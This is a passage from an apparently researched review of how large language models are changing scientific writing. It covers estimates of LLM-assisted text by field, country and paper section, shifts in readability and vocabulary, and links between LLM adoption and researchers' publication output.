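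Quick or light review may attract authors who use an LLM to produce low-effort articles. It also gets papers published sooner, which makes their LLM use look higher, as it does for fields with fast review. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that the assisted share of abstracts more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, so if the three most selective journals took a year longer to publish than MDPI, that delay could account for the whole gap between them. The real difference in delay is probably shorter and likely explains only part of the gap.

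Journals also differ in where their authors work, so differences between journals may partly reflect differences between countries, and vice versa. Kobak and colleagues looked at some combinations of country and journal. Their bound was 34% for South Korean papers in *Sensors*, compared with 25% for all papers in *Sensors* and about 20% for all South Korean papers, so neither the journal nor the country fully explains the other's high figure.

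Siler compared how much LLM-associated wording rose after 2022 in different groups of articles. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any differences in vocabulary that existed before ChatGPT. The rise was larger at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities, and larger at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors.

Finance shows a similar pattern. Thomas Walther of Utrecht University and his team analysed 41,489 articles from 34 finance journals and found that LLM-associated terms increased more in lower-ranked journals and among authors from non-English-speaking countries, according to Tech & Learning's *Academics Use AI To Write Papers Too, Says New Research*. Gross and colleagues also found more AI writing at lower-ranked PhD programmes.

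Leading journals publish AI-written text, but detectors find it in far fewer papers than word counts do. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran the detector Pangram on full articles from 13 major journals. Pangram found almost no AI text in papers from 2021 to 2024, but classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the 2025 papers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate a much higher share, 77%, for biomedical papers that year. The two estimates cover different journals, and an author who asks an LLM to polish a paragraph may add marker words without making the passage look AI-written to a classifier.

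### Prolific authors and PhD students

Authors who post many preprints use LLMs slightly more than those who post few. Liang and colleagues found this gap in both the abstracts and the introductions of computer science papers. In introductions, LLMs had modified an estimated 20.9% of the sentences by prolific first authors and 17.8% of those by others. The gap held separately in computer vision, machine learning and language processing, so it isn't just a result of prolific authors working in the fields that use LLMs most.

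Papers in crowded research areas also showed more LLM use. Liang and colleagues converted each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured its distance from the most similar abstract. LLMs had modified an estimated 23.0% of sentences in abstracts that were close to another, compared with 18.7% in more distinctive ones. Competition in a crowded area might push authors to write faster with LLMs, but LLMs might also make abstracts more alike.

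To separate these explanations, Liang and colleagues compared 2023 abstracts with those from 2022. Abstracts with high and low LLM use were about equally close to the 2022 papers, so their areas had been about equally crowded. But the abstracts with high LLM use were closer together than other 2023 papers were. This suggests that LLMs caused some of the similarity, so the similarity is weak evidence that competition leads authors to use them.

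Papers under 5,000 words had a slightly higher share than longer ones, at 22.0% against 19.3%. Computer science conferences limit the number of pages, so longer papers usually have bigger appendices. Authors with more to report may rely less on LLMs, but the difference did not appear consistently in language processing. Gender made little difference in biomedicine, where Kobak and colleagues, who inferred gender from first names, estimated at least 11% for men and at least 10% for women in 2024.

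PhD dissertations are the most direct evidence on researchers at the start of their careers. Gross and colleagues found AI writing in 29% of the US STEM dissertations filed in 2026. They also ran Pangram on a sample of complete dissertations to confirm that AI text in an abstract is a reasonable guide to AI text in the rest. The study contains no papers by senior researchers, so we can't conclude from it that students use LLMs more than their supervisors do. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed AI use, and few universities had policies that explicitly covered dissertation research.

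Gross and colleagues then linked graduates to their LinkedIn profiles. Among graduates of the same programme and cohort, those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. The association was strongest among students from the US.

They worry that students who hand over the writing to AI lose some of the practice that teaches scientists to think clearly about their work. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse order, since a student who has already decided on a job in industry has less reason to spend months perfecting a dissertation that few people will read. Comparing students within a programme rules out differences between universities and fields, but not differences in students' plans.

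### Parts of a paper

Biomedical authors appear to use LLMs most in the discussion section and least in the methods section. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated use in whole sections and in 255-word excerpts, which remove most of the effect of section length.

| Section | Median length (words) | Whole section, December 2025 | 255-word excerpt, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 68% | 67% |
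| Introduction | 595 | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 1,852 | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 78% | 68% |

The large gap between the two estimates for methods suggests that authors use LLMs on only some parts of the section. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer science and electrical engineering, where abstracts, introductions, related work and conclusions had more LLM-modified text than methods and experiments. They suggest that researchers are more comfortable using LLMs to summarize.

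Results from astronomy seem to contradict this. Saad and Ting found that marker words had become more common by a similar factor in the introduction, methods, results, discussion and conclusions.

The two findings can be compatible because similar rises in word use can produce very different estimates of prevalence. Suppose every paper is assisted, and LLMs make marker words 2.6 times as common in both the discussion and the methods, which is the overall rise in astronomy papers by 2025. Suppose also that, before LLMs, an excerpt contained on average one marker word if it came from a discussion and a quarter of one if it came from a methods section. If the words are scattered at random, the corrected bound would be 80% for the discussion and 33% for the methods. The true share is 100% in both, but the bound falls further short for the methods because marker words are rarer there.

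Holzwarth and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing a separate set of words for each section, but they may not remove it, because a short passage about reagents and sample sizes has little room for style words. Fields may also differ, since an astronomer's methods section often argues for a choice of model, while a biologist's may repeat a standard protocol almost word for word. Liang and colleagues, using a different estimator, also found less LLM text in methods sections, so the difference is probably real in the fields they studied, but it may be smaller than the twofold gap between 68% and 32%.

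### Review articles

Review articles, which summarize existing research, contain more AI text than other papers on arXiv. On 31 October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished reviews, surveys and position papers in computer science, citing an increase in LLM-generated ones. It published no figures, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026) checked the claim in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*. They used an LLM to sort papers into reviews and non-reviews by title and abstract, counting position papers as reviews. They estimated the AI-written share of each group with Pangram, an AI-text detector, and with a mixture model based on adjectives.

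| Computer science abstracts | Reviews, 2023 | Other papers, 2023 | Reviews, 2025 | Other papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 12.9% | 6.2% | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram | 7.4% | 2.7% | 43.3% | 23.3% |

The Pangram figures are more reliable for this comparison. On papers from 2020 to 2022, the mixture model gave 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers, when both should have been near zero. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this, but the correction for reviews is as large as their 2023 estimate. Pangram had no false positives on the earlier papers.

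Reviews seem to differ from other papers more in their abstracts than in their full text. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged 51% of the reviews and 59% of the other papers. Reviews still had the higher rate overall in 2025, 26% compared with 16%.

Banning reviews would remove a small part of the AI text on arXiv. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that Pangram would flag 4,783 reviews in computer science and 26,801 other papers, almost six times as many. The ban affects some subfields far more than others, because reviews make up 49% of papers in the computers and society category but only 2% in computer vision.

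The biomedical figures above provide little information about reviews because Holzwarth and colleagues kept only papers with an introduction, methods, results and discussion. This excluded most narrative reviews without a methods section.

### When the mix of papers looks like a difference between fields

If LLM use depends on authors' language, disciplines can have different rates simply because they have different authors. Take the two pooled estimates, 37% for English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest, and assume that they apply equally in every discipline. A discipline in which 80% of authors work in English-speaking countries would have a prevalence of

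0.8 × 37% + 0.2 × 72% = 44%

and one in which 20% of them do would have

0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 72% = 65%

The two disciplines differ by 21 points even though discipline itself has no effect. Researchers could remove this difference by estimating prevalence separately for each language group and giving each group the same weight in every discipline. With equal weights, both disciplines would come out at about 55%.

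44% and 65% also happen to be Saad and Ting's estimates for instrumentation and cosmology. Their model doesn't include authors' country or language. Instrument builders and cosmologists probably differ much less in nationality than the two imaginary disciplines do, but some of the 21-point gap could come from differences in authors' country or language.

The type of paper can have the same effect. Across ten categories of computer science, Elazar and Antoniak found a correlation of 0.89 between the share of papers that are reviews and the share that Pangram flagged as AI-written. A category such as computers and society may rank high partly because so many of its papers are reviews.

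Few studies adjust for the mix of authors when they compare disciplines. The Scopus word counts in the previous section are raw shares for each subject area. Siler examined discipline, region, publisher and institution in the same articles, but comparing the rise in each discipline doesn't by itself account for a different mix of countries. Liang and colleagues don't adjust their ranking either, but their regional results show that regional mix alone can't explain computer science's lead over mathematics in 2024. All four regions had similar estimates in computer science, so if mathematicians in each region had used LLMs as much as computer scientists there, mathematics would have had a similar share whatever its mix of regions, but its share was only about a third as large.

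Gross and colleagues compare PhD graduates from the same programme and cohort, so differences between fields are less likely to explain the link with later careers. Their comparison does not show how the fields rank.

Estimates for countries partly reflect the fields each country specializes in. Holzwarth and colleagues didn't split their country estimates by field, so China's 82% depends partly on what Chinese biomedical researchers study. Kobak and colleagues combined country and field for some groups in 2024. Their bound was about 20% for papers from China and about 20% for computational papers, but 41% for computational papers from China. If country and field each added their own excess to the overall 13.5%, the bound for the combined group would be only about 27%. A single figure for a country or field can therefore hide groups with much higher use.

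## What language models do to readability, vocabulary and style

Researchers also measure the prose as a whole, because counts of marker words don't show whether papers have become harder to read. In most fields they have examined, papers written since 2022 use longer words than earlier ones, and standard readability formulas rate them as harder to read. When researchers have had LLMs judge readability, however, the ratings have contradicted the formulas. Researchers disagree about whether vocabulary has become more varied and whether authors now express less caution.

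### What the measures count

Flesch reading ease, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, combines average sentence length with average word length:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. A score of 100 matches the reading level of a ten- or eleven-year-old, scores from 0 to 30 suit university graduates, and very hard texts score below zero. In practice, word length affects the score far more than sentence length. An extra tenth of a syllable per word lowers the score by 8.5 points, and an author would have to cut about eight words from the average sentence to offset that.

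The Flesch–Kincaid grade level converts the same two quantities into years of schooling. The Gunning fog index also estimates years of schooling, but it uses the percentage of complex words. These have three or more syllables, leaving out proper nouns and syllables that come from endings such as "-ing" and "-ed":

fog index = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

Other formulas replace syllables with letters, or with the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 that American nine- and ten-year-olds know.

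Lexical diversity is the variety of an author's vocabulary. The simplest measure, the type-token ratio, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words such as "the" and "of" keep repeating. Two other measures correct for length. The moving-average type-token ratio averages the ratio over a sliding window of fixed size, and the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is roughly the number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive.

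Researchers measure hedging and promotion by counting words from a list. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, count twelve hedging expressions, including "may", "suggest" and "possibly". Lists of promotional language contain words that stress importance, novelty or scale. These counts ignore context, so a "may" inside a quotation counts as the author's own caution.

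### One sentence before and after polishing

An invented example shows how polishing affects the scores. Suppose an engineer writes:

"We tested a new method for finding cracks in old bridges, and it missed fewer cracks than visual inspection did."

She asks an LLM for a more academic version and gets:

"We evaluate a novel approach for detecting structural cracks in aging bridges, demonstrating enhanced sensitivity compared with conventional visual inspection."

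| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 | 20 |
| Syllables | 29 | 47 |
| Complex words | 2 | 7 |
| Flesch reading ease | 206.8 − 20.3 − 122.7 = 63.9 | 206.8 − 20.3 − 198.8 = −12.3 |
| Gunning fog index | 0.4 × (20 + 10) = 12 | 0.4 × (20 + 35) = 22 |
| Type-token ratio | 19/20 = 0.95 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

Both sentences have 20 words, so the whole 76-point fall in the Flesch score comes from longer words. Polishing also slightly raised lexical diversity, because the plain sentence repeats "cracks". Real abstracts change much less, because they have several sentences and an LLM rarely replaces so many words in each.

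The scores don't depend on who is reading. A bridge engineer might find the second sentence just as easy, since "sensitivity" is the exact term for the share of real cracks that a method finds, but a town councillor probably would not. The Flesch and fog scores would also stay the same if someone shuffled the words of either sentence.

### Scientific prose was already getting harder

*The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues, 2017) scored 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 highly cited journals, mostly biomedical. The Flesch score fell by about 0.19 points a year. The share of abstracts scoring below zero rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015. Only two of the journals became clearly easier to read.

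Abstracts with more authors were harder to read, but readability declined similarly whatever the number of authors, so growing teams can't explain the decline. It was partly explained by the increasing use of general scientific vocabulary, words such as "furthermore" and "novel" that scientists use in every field. Scientists were therefore moving towards a more formal shared vocabulary decades before LLMs were available.

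Ophthalmology abstracts, by contrast, became slightly easier to read from 2000 to 2023, by about two Flesch points in total (Neubauer, Bartz-Schmidt and Gelisken, 2026, *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*). Three-quarters of the 198,201 abstracts were structured, with headings such as "Methods" and "Results", and these became easier while the unstructured ones became harder. Any later change should therefore be compared with the earlier trend in the same field, and preferably in the same type of abstract.

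### Longer words since 2022

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, analyzed 823,798 arXiv abstracts from 2014 to 2023 in computer science, physics and mathematics. The average Flesch score fell faster than before in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, dropping 5.6% from 2022. Computer science changed the most and mathematics the least. The percentage is hard to interpret because the Flesch scale has no true zero. A fall of one point is 2% of a score of 50 but 10% of a score of 10.

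Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analyzed 638,937 preprint abstracts up to April 2026. They used an interrupted time series to compare the trends before and after November 2022. The required reading level rose faster after that date in all four groups of abstracts. The yearly increase grew by 0.54 school grades in artificial intelligence, 0.55 in quantitative biology, 0.36 in statistics and 0.17 on medRxiv. If the extra rise in artificial intelligence was steady, it totaled nearly two grades by April 2026.

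The medRxiv figure is the least certain because the server's records begin in June 2019. Its trend before November 2022 is based on 41 months, most of them during the pandemic. To check the method, Hubarava and Ineichen also tested earlier break dates. November 2022 gave the largest change in slope in 19 of 20 comparisons.

Neubauer and colleagues used their model to estimate the date of the break in ophthalmology, which came out as October 2023. After that, the Flesch score fell by 0.222 points a month, or 2.7 a year, about 14 times the long-run rate of decline that Plavén-Sigray and colleagues measured in their journals. A delay of almost a year after ChatGPT's release is plausible because journal articles take months to publish.

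The longest full-text record is from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. The typical Flesch score fell from 29.4 in 2021–2023 to 22.3 in 2024–2026, the largest three-year shift in the conference's history.

However, the decline at CHI began before ChatGPT. The score fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 28.3 in 2023, or 1.3 points a year, and authors submitted the 2023 papers in September 2022. From 2023 to 2026 it fell by 3.2 points a year. About half of that later fall came in 2026, which Kosch and colleagues treat as provisional because punctuation also changed that year in ways that might reflect how the publisher produced the papers. Without 2026, the later fall is about 2.4 points a year, still nearly twice the earlier rate. CHI also abolished page limits in 2021,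 which may have affected the earlier decline, although average word length later rose by about the same amount in short and long papers.

Longer words account for most of the change in grade level. In the three arXiv groups, Hubarava and Ineichen attribute 80% to 94% of it to syllables per word. Sentence structure became simpler, with phrases nested less deeply. At CHI, the average sentence became one word shorter.

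The average word can also get longer because authors drop short ones. "Adaptation of the user interface" has 11 syllables in five words, or 2.2 per word. "User interface adaptation" has nine in three, or 3.0 per word, though none of its words is longer. Kosch and colleagues found that the drop in the use of "of" was the clearest difference between recent and older papers. Hubarava and Ineichen found that in artificial intelligence abstracts, words such as "the" and "a" inside prepositional phrases fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per 1,000 words. Phrases like "user interface adaptation" may be harder to read, as the formulas score them, because the reader has to work out how the nouns relate.

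### How much of the change comes from LLMs

Some of the change could come from new research topics, which bring new long words. To test this, Kosch and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish CHI papers from before and after 2024 by their function words alone, such as "of" and "while", which have little to do with a paper's topic. Given one paper from each period, the classifier would identify the later one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same procedure with a dividing line at 2014 reached only 58%. Topics alone therefore can't explain the change.

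A change in who publishes can't fully explain the decline in readability. Neubauer and colleagues followed 6,418 authors who published both before and after October 2023. Their abstracts had been getting slightly easier to read, then became harder by 0.17 points a month. The decline was about three times as steep for first authors based outside English-speaking countries, where estimated LLM use is also higher. Readability also began to vary more between abstracts, as would happen if only some authors had changed how they write.

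Sanger and Maurer examined 149,452 abstracts published by the American Society of Civil Engineers from 2000 to 2025. They flagged 1,701 from 2024 and 2025 as probably LLM-influenced because each contained at least two common marker words and two rare ones. The flagged abstracts required a higher reading level than the rest and used fewer hedges and passive constructions.

This comparison is partly circular. Many marker words, such as "demonstrate" and "underscore", are long, so abstracts chosen for containing them will tend to score as harder to read even if no LLM was used. Sanger and Maurer could have measured this effect, because their rule also flagged nearly 1% of abstracts from before 2023, but they left those abstracts out of the style analysis. If those abstracts were also harder to read than others from the same period, part of the difference would come from the selection.

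In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 revise 3,000 passages from language-processing papers published in 2022. Their ten prompts, such as "Improve the following", were based on ones that colleagues and students reported using. The revised passages had longer words and more adverbial clauses than the originals. Papers from mid-2023 to the end of 2024 differed from those of 2020–2022 in the same ways. In both comparisons, words such as "utilize" and "comprehensive" replaced "use" and "good".

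The features that Miletić and Falk measured explained 29% of the variation between original and revised passages, but under 6% of the variation between papers from the two periods. The difference may be weaker in real papers because authors revised only some of their paragraphs with an LLM. The experiment used only one model, which is now old, so it can't show what current models do to the same passages.

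### Variety, caution and promotion

| Study | Material | Lexical diversity | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | arXiv abstracts to 2023 | Up | |
| Neubauer and colleagues | Ophthalmology abstracts to 2025 | Up | |
| Sanger and Maurer | Civil engineering abstracts to 2025 | Up | Down |
| Kosch and colleagues | Full CHI papers to 2026 | Up | Flat |
| Miletić and Falk | Language-processing papers to 2024, and GPT-3.5 revisions | Down | |
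| Hubarava and Ineichen | Preprint abstracts to 2026 | | Down on arXiv, up on medRxiv |

Four of the five results on lexical diversity show an increase. At CHI, MTLD rose by 19% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. In civil engineering, the type-token ratio fell from 0.62 in 2000 to 0.57 in 2023, probably in part because abstracts grew from about 150 words to 200 over the study period. The ratio then rose, even though abstracts did not get shorter.

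Miletić and Falk's contrary result could be due to GPT-3.5. At CHI, lexical diversity (MTLD) rose from 91.8 in 2023 to 128.9 in 2026, so most of the increase came after the period they studied and after GPT-3.5 had gone out of use. But Bao and colleagues found greater diversity in 2023, when GPT-3.5 was still common, so a change of model can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of measure may matter more. Miletić and Falk used Simpson's D, which depends on the chance that two words drawn at random from a text are the same. A higher value usually means more repetition, but some versions reverse the scale, so the conclusion depends on which version the software calculates. Miletić and Falk also found higher entropy in the revised passages, which normally indicates a more varied and evenly used vocabulary. Repeating their experiment with MTLD and a newer model would show whether the disagreement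 is real.

New subject matter could also raise diversity in real papers, even if no one used LLMs. Bao and colleagues counted 76,823 new words, including the names of new models, in computer science abstracts over the decade, compared with 14,097 in mathematics.

The results for hedging don't support a general claim that LLMs make scientists sound more certain. Hedges in CHI papers rose only slightly, from 95.9 to 97.8 per 10,000 words. Hubarava and Ineichen used the same word list for arXiv and medRxiv and found opposite trends, so the choice of list can't explain the difference. Authors in different fields may start with different writing habits or ask LLMs for different things.

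Boosters, words that strengthen a claim, became more common in CHI papers, rising from 42.5 to 49.4 per 10,000 words. But the list of boosters includes "demonstrate", so an author who replaces "find" with "demonstrate" raises the count without necessarily making a stronger claim.

Promotional language has also increased in machine learning. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted words from their list of sensational language in abstracts from NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or about one extra word in a 200-word abstract. The gap between machine learning and other arXiv fields widened faster after 2022, but much of the rise may have happened before then.

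### Formulas and LLM judges disagree

Rangarajan and Krishnan also scored the readability of 24,772 NeurIPS abstracts from 1987 to 2024 in two ways, with opposite results. The Flesch score fell from about 24 to about 13, and the other 14 formulas they applied also showed the text becoming harder to read. They then asked six open-weight LLMs to rate each abstract from 1 (requires expert knowledge) to 5 (readable by the general population). The ratings were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose sharply for all six models and all three versions of the prompt.

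The size of that rise is hard to judge because Rangarajan and Krishnan expressed each model's ratings relative to their usual variation before 2023. If nearly all NeurIPS abstracts score between 1 and 2, a rise that looks sharp on this scale could be a small fraction of a point in the original ratings.

They attribute the conflict to the LLM judges, which they think respond to the surface fluency of AI-assisted text and give too little weight to the long words and dense phrases that burden a reader's memory. They cite the study that supplied their prompts as support, but its main result favours the LLM judges. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas and five LLMs with human ratings of summaries. Six of the formulas had a correlation below 0.3 with the human ratings, including the popular Flesch–Kincaid grade level at only 0.16.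 All five LLMs agreed with people better than any formula did.

*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports a similar result on five datasets, where LLM judges were consistently among the measures closest to human judgments. They were also more sensitive to specialised terms and sentence structure than some other language-model measures, which suggests that they do not overlook difficult vocabulary.

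Readability formulas also miss difficulties that a person would notice. A formula that counts letters scores an unexplained acronym such as "RLHF" as an easy four-letter word. Acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts rose from about 1.0 to 2.8 per 100 words between 1987 and 2024, and 89% of distinct acronyms appeared fewer than ten times. But a long technical term lowers the Flesch score even when the author explains it in the next clause.

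Even so, the LLM judges' agreement with people on other texts doesn't show that their ratings of the NeurIPS abstracts are right. An LLM may prefer prose that resembles its own output, and such a bias would raise ratings just when authors began using LLMs. Rangarajan and Krishnan had no human ratings of the NeurIPS abstracts. Blind ratings of abstracts from 2021 and 2024 by machine learning researchers would be a direct test.

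The two instruments can also both be accurate, because they measure different things. An LLM may replace plain words with longer ones while making sentences clearer and putting them in a better order. The Flesch score would reflect the longer words but little of the improvement in clarity and order.

### What readers prefer

The expert ratings that Miletić and Falk collected agree more with the LLM judges than with the formulas. The experts tended to find passages clearer after GPT-3.5 had lengthened the words. Twenty language-processing researchers compared 200 pairs of original passages and GPT-3.5 revisions, with two researchers rating each pair. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 2 is the maximum, they preferred the revisions by 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity. The 0.08 preference for trustworthiness was small enough to be due to chance.

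The preferences were modest, and some raters favoured the originals on trustworthiness and authenticity. Miletić and Falk had also chosen the pairs from the 300 in which the two versions differed most, so a typical edit would probably matter less to readers. In interviews afterwards, five of the raters were generally negative about LLM writing, although the group's ratings had been favourable. Raters might therefore have scored a passage lower if they had known that an LLM had revised it.

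None of these instruments measures understanding. Raters judged clarity partly by the statement "I read this text smoothly and fluently", but someone can read a passage smoothly and still misunderstand its claim. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues cite an experiment in which academics better understood abstracts that researchers had rewritten to be more readable. They also cite evidence that rewriting a text only to improve its readability score doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand.

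Hubarava and Ineichen call for studies of reading time and comprehension. Paired passages like Miletić and Falk's would suit such a study if someone first checked that the LLM had not changed the meaning. Researchers could then give each reader one version of a passage, ask every reader the same questions, and compare the answers of specialists with those of people from other fields.

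## Output, language barriers and uniformity

Authors whose abstracts start to show signs of LLM use go on to post more papers than similar authors whose abstracts do not. Researchers cannot easily tell how much of the increase LLMs cause, partly because an author who posts more papers gives them more chances to detect LLM use. The increase is largest among authors who probably learned English as a second language. Over the same period, references to papers that do not exist have become much more common.

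### Output before and after adoption

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, including 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN and 221,000 from bioRxiv. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word frequency between the original and rewritten versions to score later abstracts for signs of LLM use. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that scored above a threshold.

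They then counted the monthly preprints of 168,553 authors from January 2022 onwards and compared the change in each adopter's output with the change among similar authors who had not adopted. This difference-in-differences design controls for fixed traits of each author, such as a habit of publishing a lot, and for anything that affected both groups equally. They left out the core AI subfields so that the rapid growth of AI research would not inflate the result.

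| Increase in output after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| East Asian names, any institution | 43.0% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The paper's main text reports a 43.0% increase on arXiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, but a figure caption and the table give 37.7% for this group and 43.0% for everyone with an East Asian name. With either figure, the group's increase was larger than that for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

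Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater effort of writing in a second language. Names are a rough guide to that effort, since someone with a Korean name may have grown up speaking English. The difference between authors with Asian names in Asia and those in the US, UK, Canada and Australia was statistically significant only on bioRxiv.

Adopters also changed what they cited. They cited 11.9% more books, and their median reference was about four and a half months newer. The works they cited had 2.3% fewer citations on average, although newer works would have fewer because they have had less time to be cited. On SSRN, the changes in book citations and in citation counts could both be due to chance.

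A second dataset supports the citation result without relying on detecting LLM text. In February 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare readers arriving from Bing and Google. After the change, Bing readers opened books 26.3% more often than expected from the comparison with Google, and they opened newer and less-cited papers. Some Bing readers must have used ordinary search, so the effect on chatbot users could be larger.

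### Why adopters might have published more anyway

Kusumegi and colleagues say they do not identify a causal effect. Researchers choose when to start using an LLM, and they may do so when they have a backlog of results to write up, a new grant or a job application due. In those cases, their output would have risen even without the LLM.

Detection adds a second problem, because an author can be classified as an adopter only by posting a paper. Suppose that LLMs had no effect on output and that every abstract had a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold. An author with one abstract in 2023 would have a 10% chance of counting as an adopter, and an author with four would have a 34% chance. Authors whose output happened to rise that year would be overrepresented among adopters. The design removes only the differences between authors that stay constant, so it does not remove this bias.

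Abstracts are also an imperfect record of who used an LLM. If one co-author used an LLM to polish the abstract, the others count as adopters even if they never used one. Authors who heavily edit LLM text, or who use an LLM only in the body of a paper, remain in the comparison group. If the tools do raise output, these undetected users make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

### Peer-reviewed journals and whole repositories

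In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) counted journal articles rather than preprints, because a rise in preprints could consist of papers that never pass peer review. The articles were in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. They classified authors as LLM users if 12 marker words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022, then paired each of 53,709 users with an author who had a similar record before ChatGPT.

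Users published 19% more papers than their counterparts in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The matched authors averaged 0.64 papers in 2022, so 72% more is a little under half a paper a year. With other definitions of a user, the 2025 figure ranged from 52% to 88%. The increase was similar in all three fields and for men and women. It was larger for authors within seven years of their first publication and for those in countries where the main language is far from English, such as China and Japan.

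Users' articles in the top 5% of journals rose by 81% in 2025 and their other articles by 71%, while the average prestige of the journals they published in rose by only about 1%. The extra papers therefore did not go mainly to weak journals. Users' best placement each year improved and their worst declined, but publishing more usually has both effects. When Filimonovic and colleagues held the number of papers constant, the best placement was still 2.8% higher in 2025, and the decline in the worst was no longer statistically significant.

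The detection problem may be more serious here than in the preprint study. Marker words are rare in titles and abstracts, so an author with five articles after 2022 is more likely to have used a marker word than an author with one. Marker words also became more common each year, so the method probably favours authors who published a lot in 2025, which could account for part of the growth from 19% to 72%. Filimonovic and colleagues still found an increase of more than 50% when they required a larger rise in marker words, but authors with more papers would still be more likely to be detected. Classifying authors by their 2023 papers alone, and then measuring their output in 2024 and 2025, would avoid most of the problem.

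Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?*, counted 2.11 million preprints from January 2016 to August 2025 on arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv and SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences. Without trying to identify users of AI tools, they tested whether monthly totals departed from their earlier trend after ChatGPT's release. The monthly total on arXiv then grew by 477 more submissions each month than before. The figure was 30 on bioRxiv and 18 on medRxiv. On SocArXiv it was 2, with a standard error of 5, so there is no evidence of a change.

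Their model also gives a one-off drop of 42,045 monthly submissions to arXiv at ChatGPT's release, which they read as a short-term contraction. arXiv received only about 20,600 submissions a month two years later, so it can't have lost 42,000 in 2022. The number is probably an artifact of the formula, which also adds the change in slope multiplied by the number of months since the data began. That added amount was about 39,600 in November 2022 (month 83), which leaves a drop of about 2,400.

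The same arithmetic gives a gain of about 8,100 submissions by September 2024, or 65% more than the model would otherwise predict. Even if every arXiv author had adopted an LLM, an increase of 36% per author would not produce that. Other causes must have contributed, and the growth of AI research is an obvious one. Qi and colleagues found that the share of arXiv preprints about AI rose from under 5% before ChatGPT to nearly 20% by mid-2025. (When they compare "adoption" between disciplines, they mean this share of papers about AI, which is not evidence of who writes with an LLM.)

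Average output per author changed much less than repository totals. On arXiv it drifted up within a range of 2.3 to 2.7 preprints a year, and on bioRxiv and SocArXiv it stayed between 1.4 and 1.9. This is compatible with Kusumegi and colleagues' results, because if a quarter of arXiv authors raised their output by 36%, the average would rise by only 9%. The percentage increase may have been smaller on arXiv than on bioRxiv because arXiv authors already posted more often. A 36% increase on 2.5 preprints for arXiv and a 53% increase on 1.65 for bioRxiv both add about 0.9 preprints a year.

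### Levelling and homogenisation

Convergence means that the writing of different groups of authors becomes more alike. It can be interpreted as levelling, in which second-language authors catch up with native speakers and overcome a disadvantage, or as homogenisation, in which all authors, including native speakers, write more alike and research writing loses variety.

*Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for levelling. The study analyzed 1.25 million arXiv abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024, using GPT-4o to classify authors as native or non-native English speakers based on their names. In a check of 100 authors, 11 classifications did not match the country of the author's first degree. The study then forecast how abstracts would have changed without LLMs and compared the forecast with actual abstracts from October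 and early November 2024.

| Authors of the abstract | Rise in type-token ratio | Rise in reading level (US school grades) |
|---|---|---|
| All native speakers | 0.005 (could be zero) | 0.56 |
| Mixed | 0.012 | 0.63 |
| All non-native speakers | 0.017 | 0.88 |

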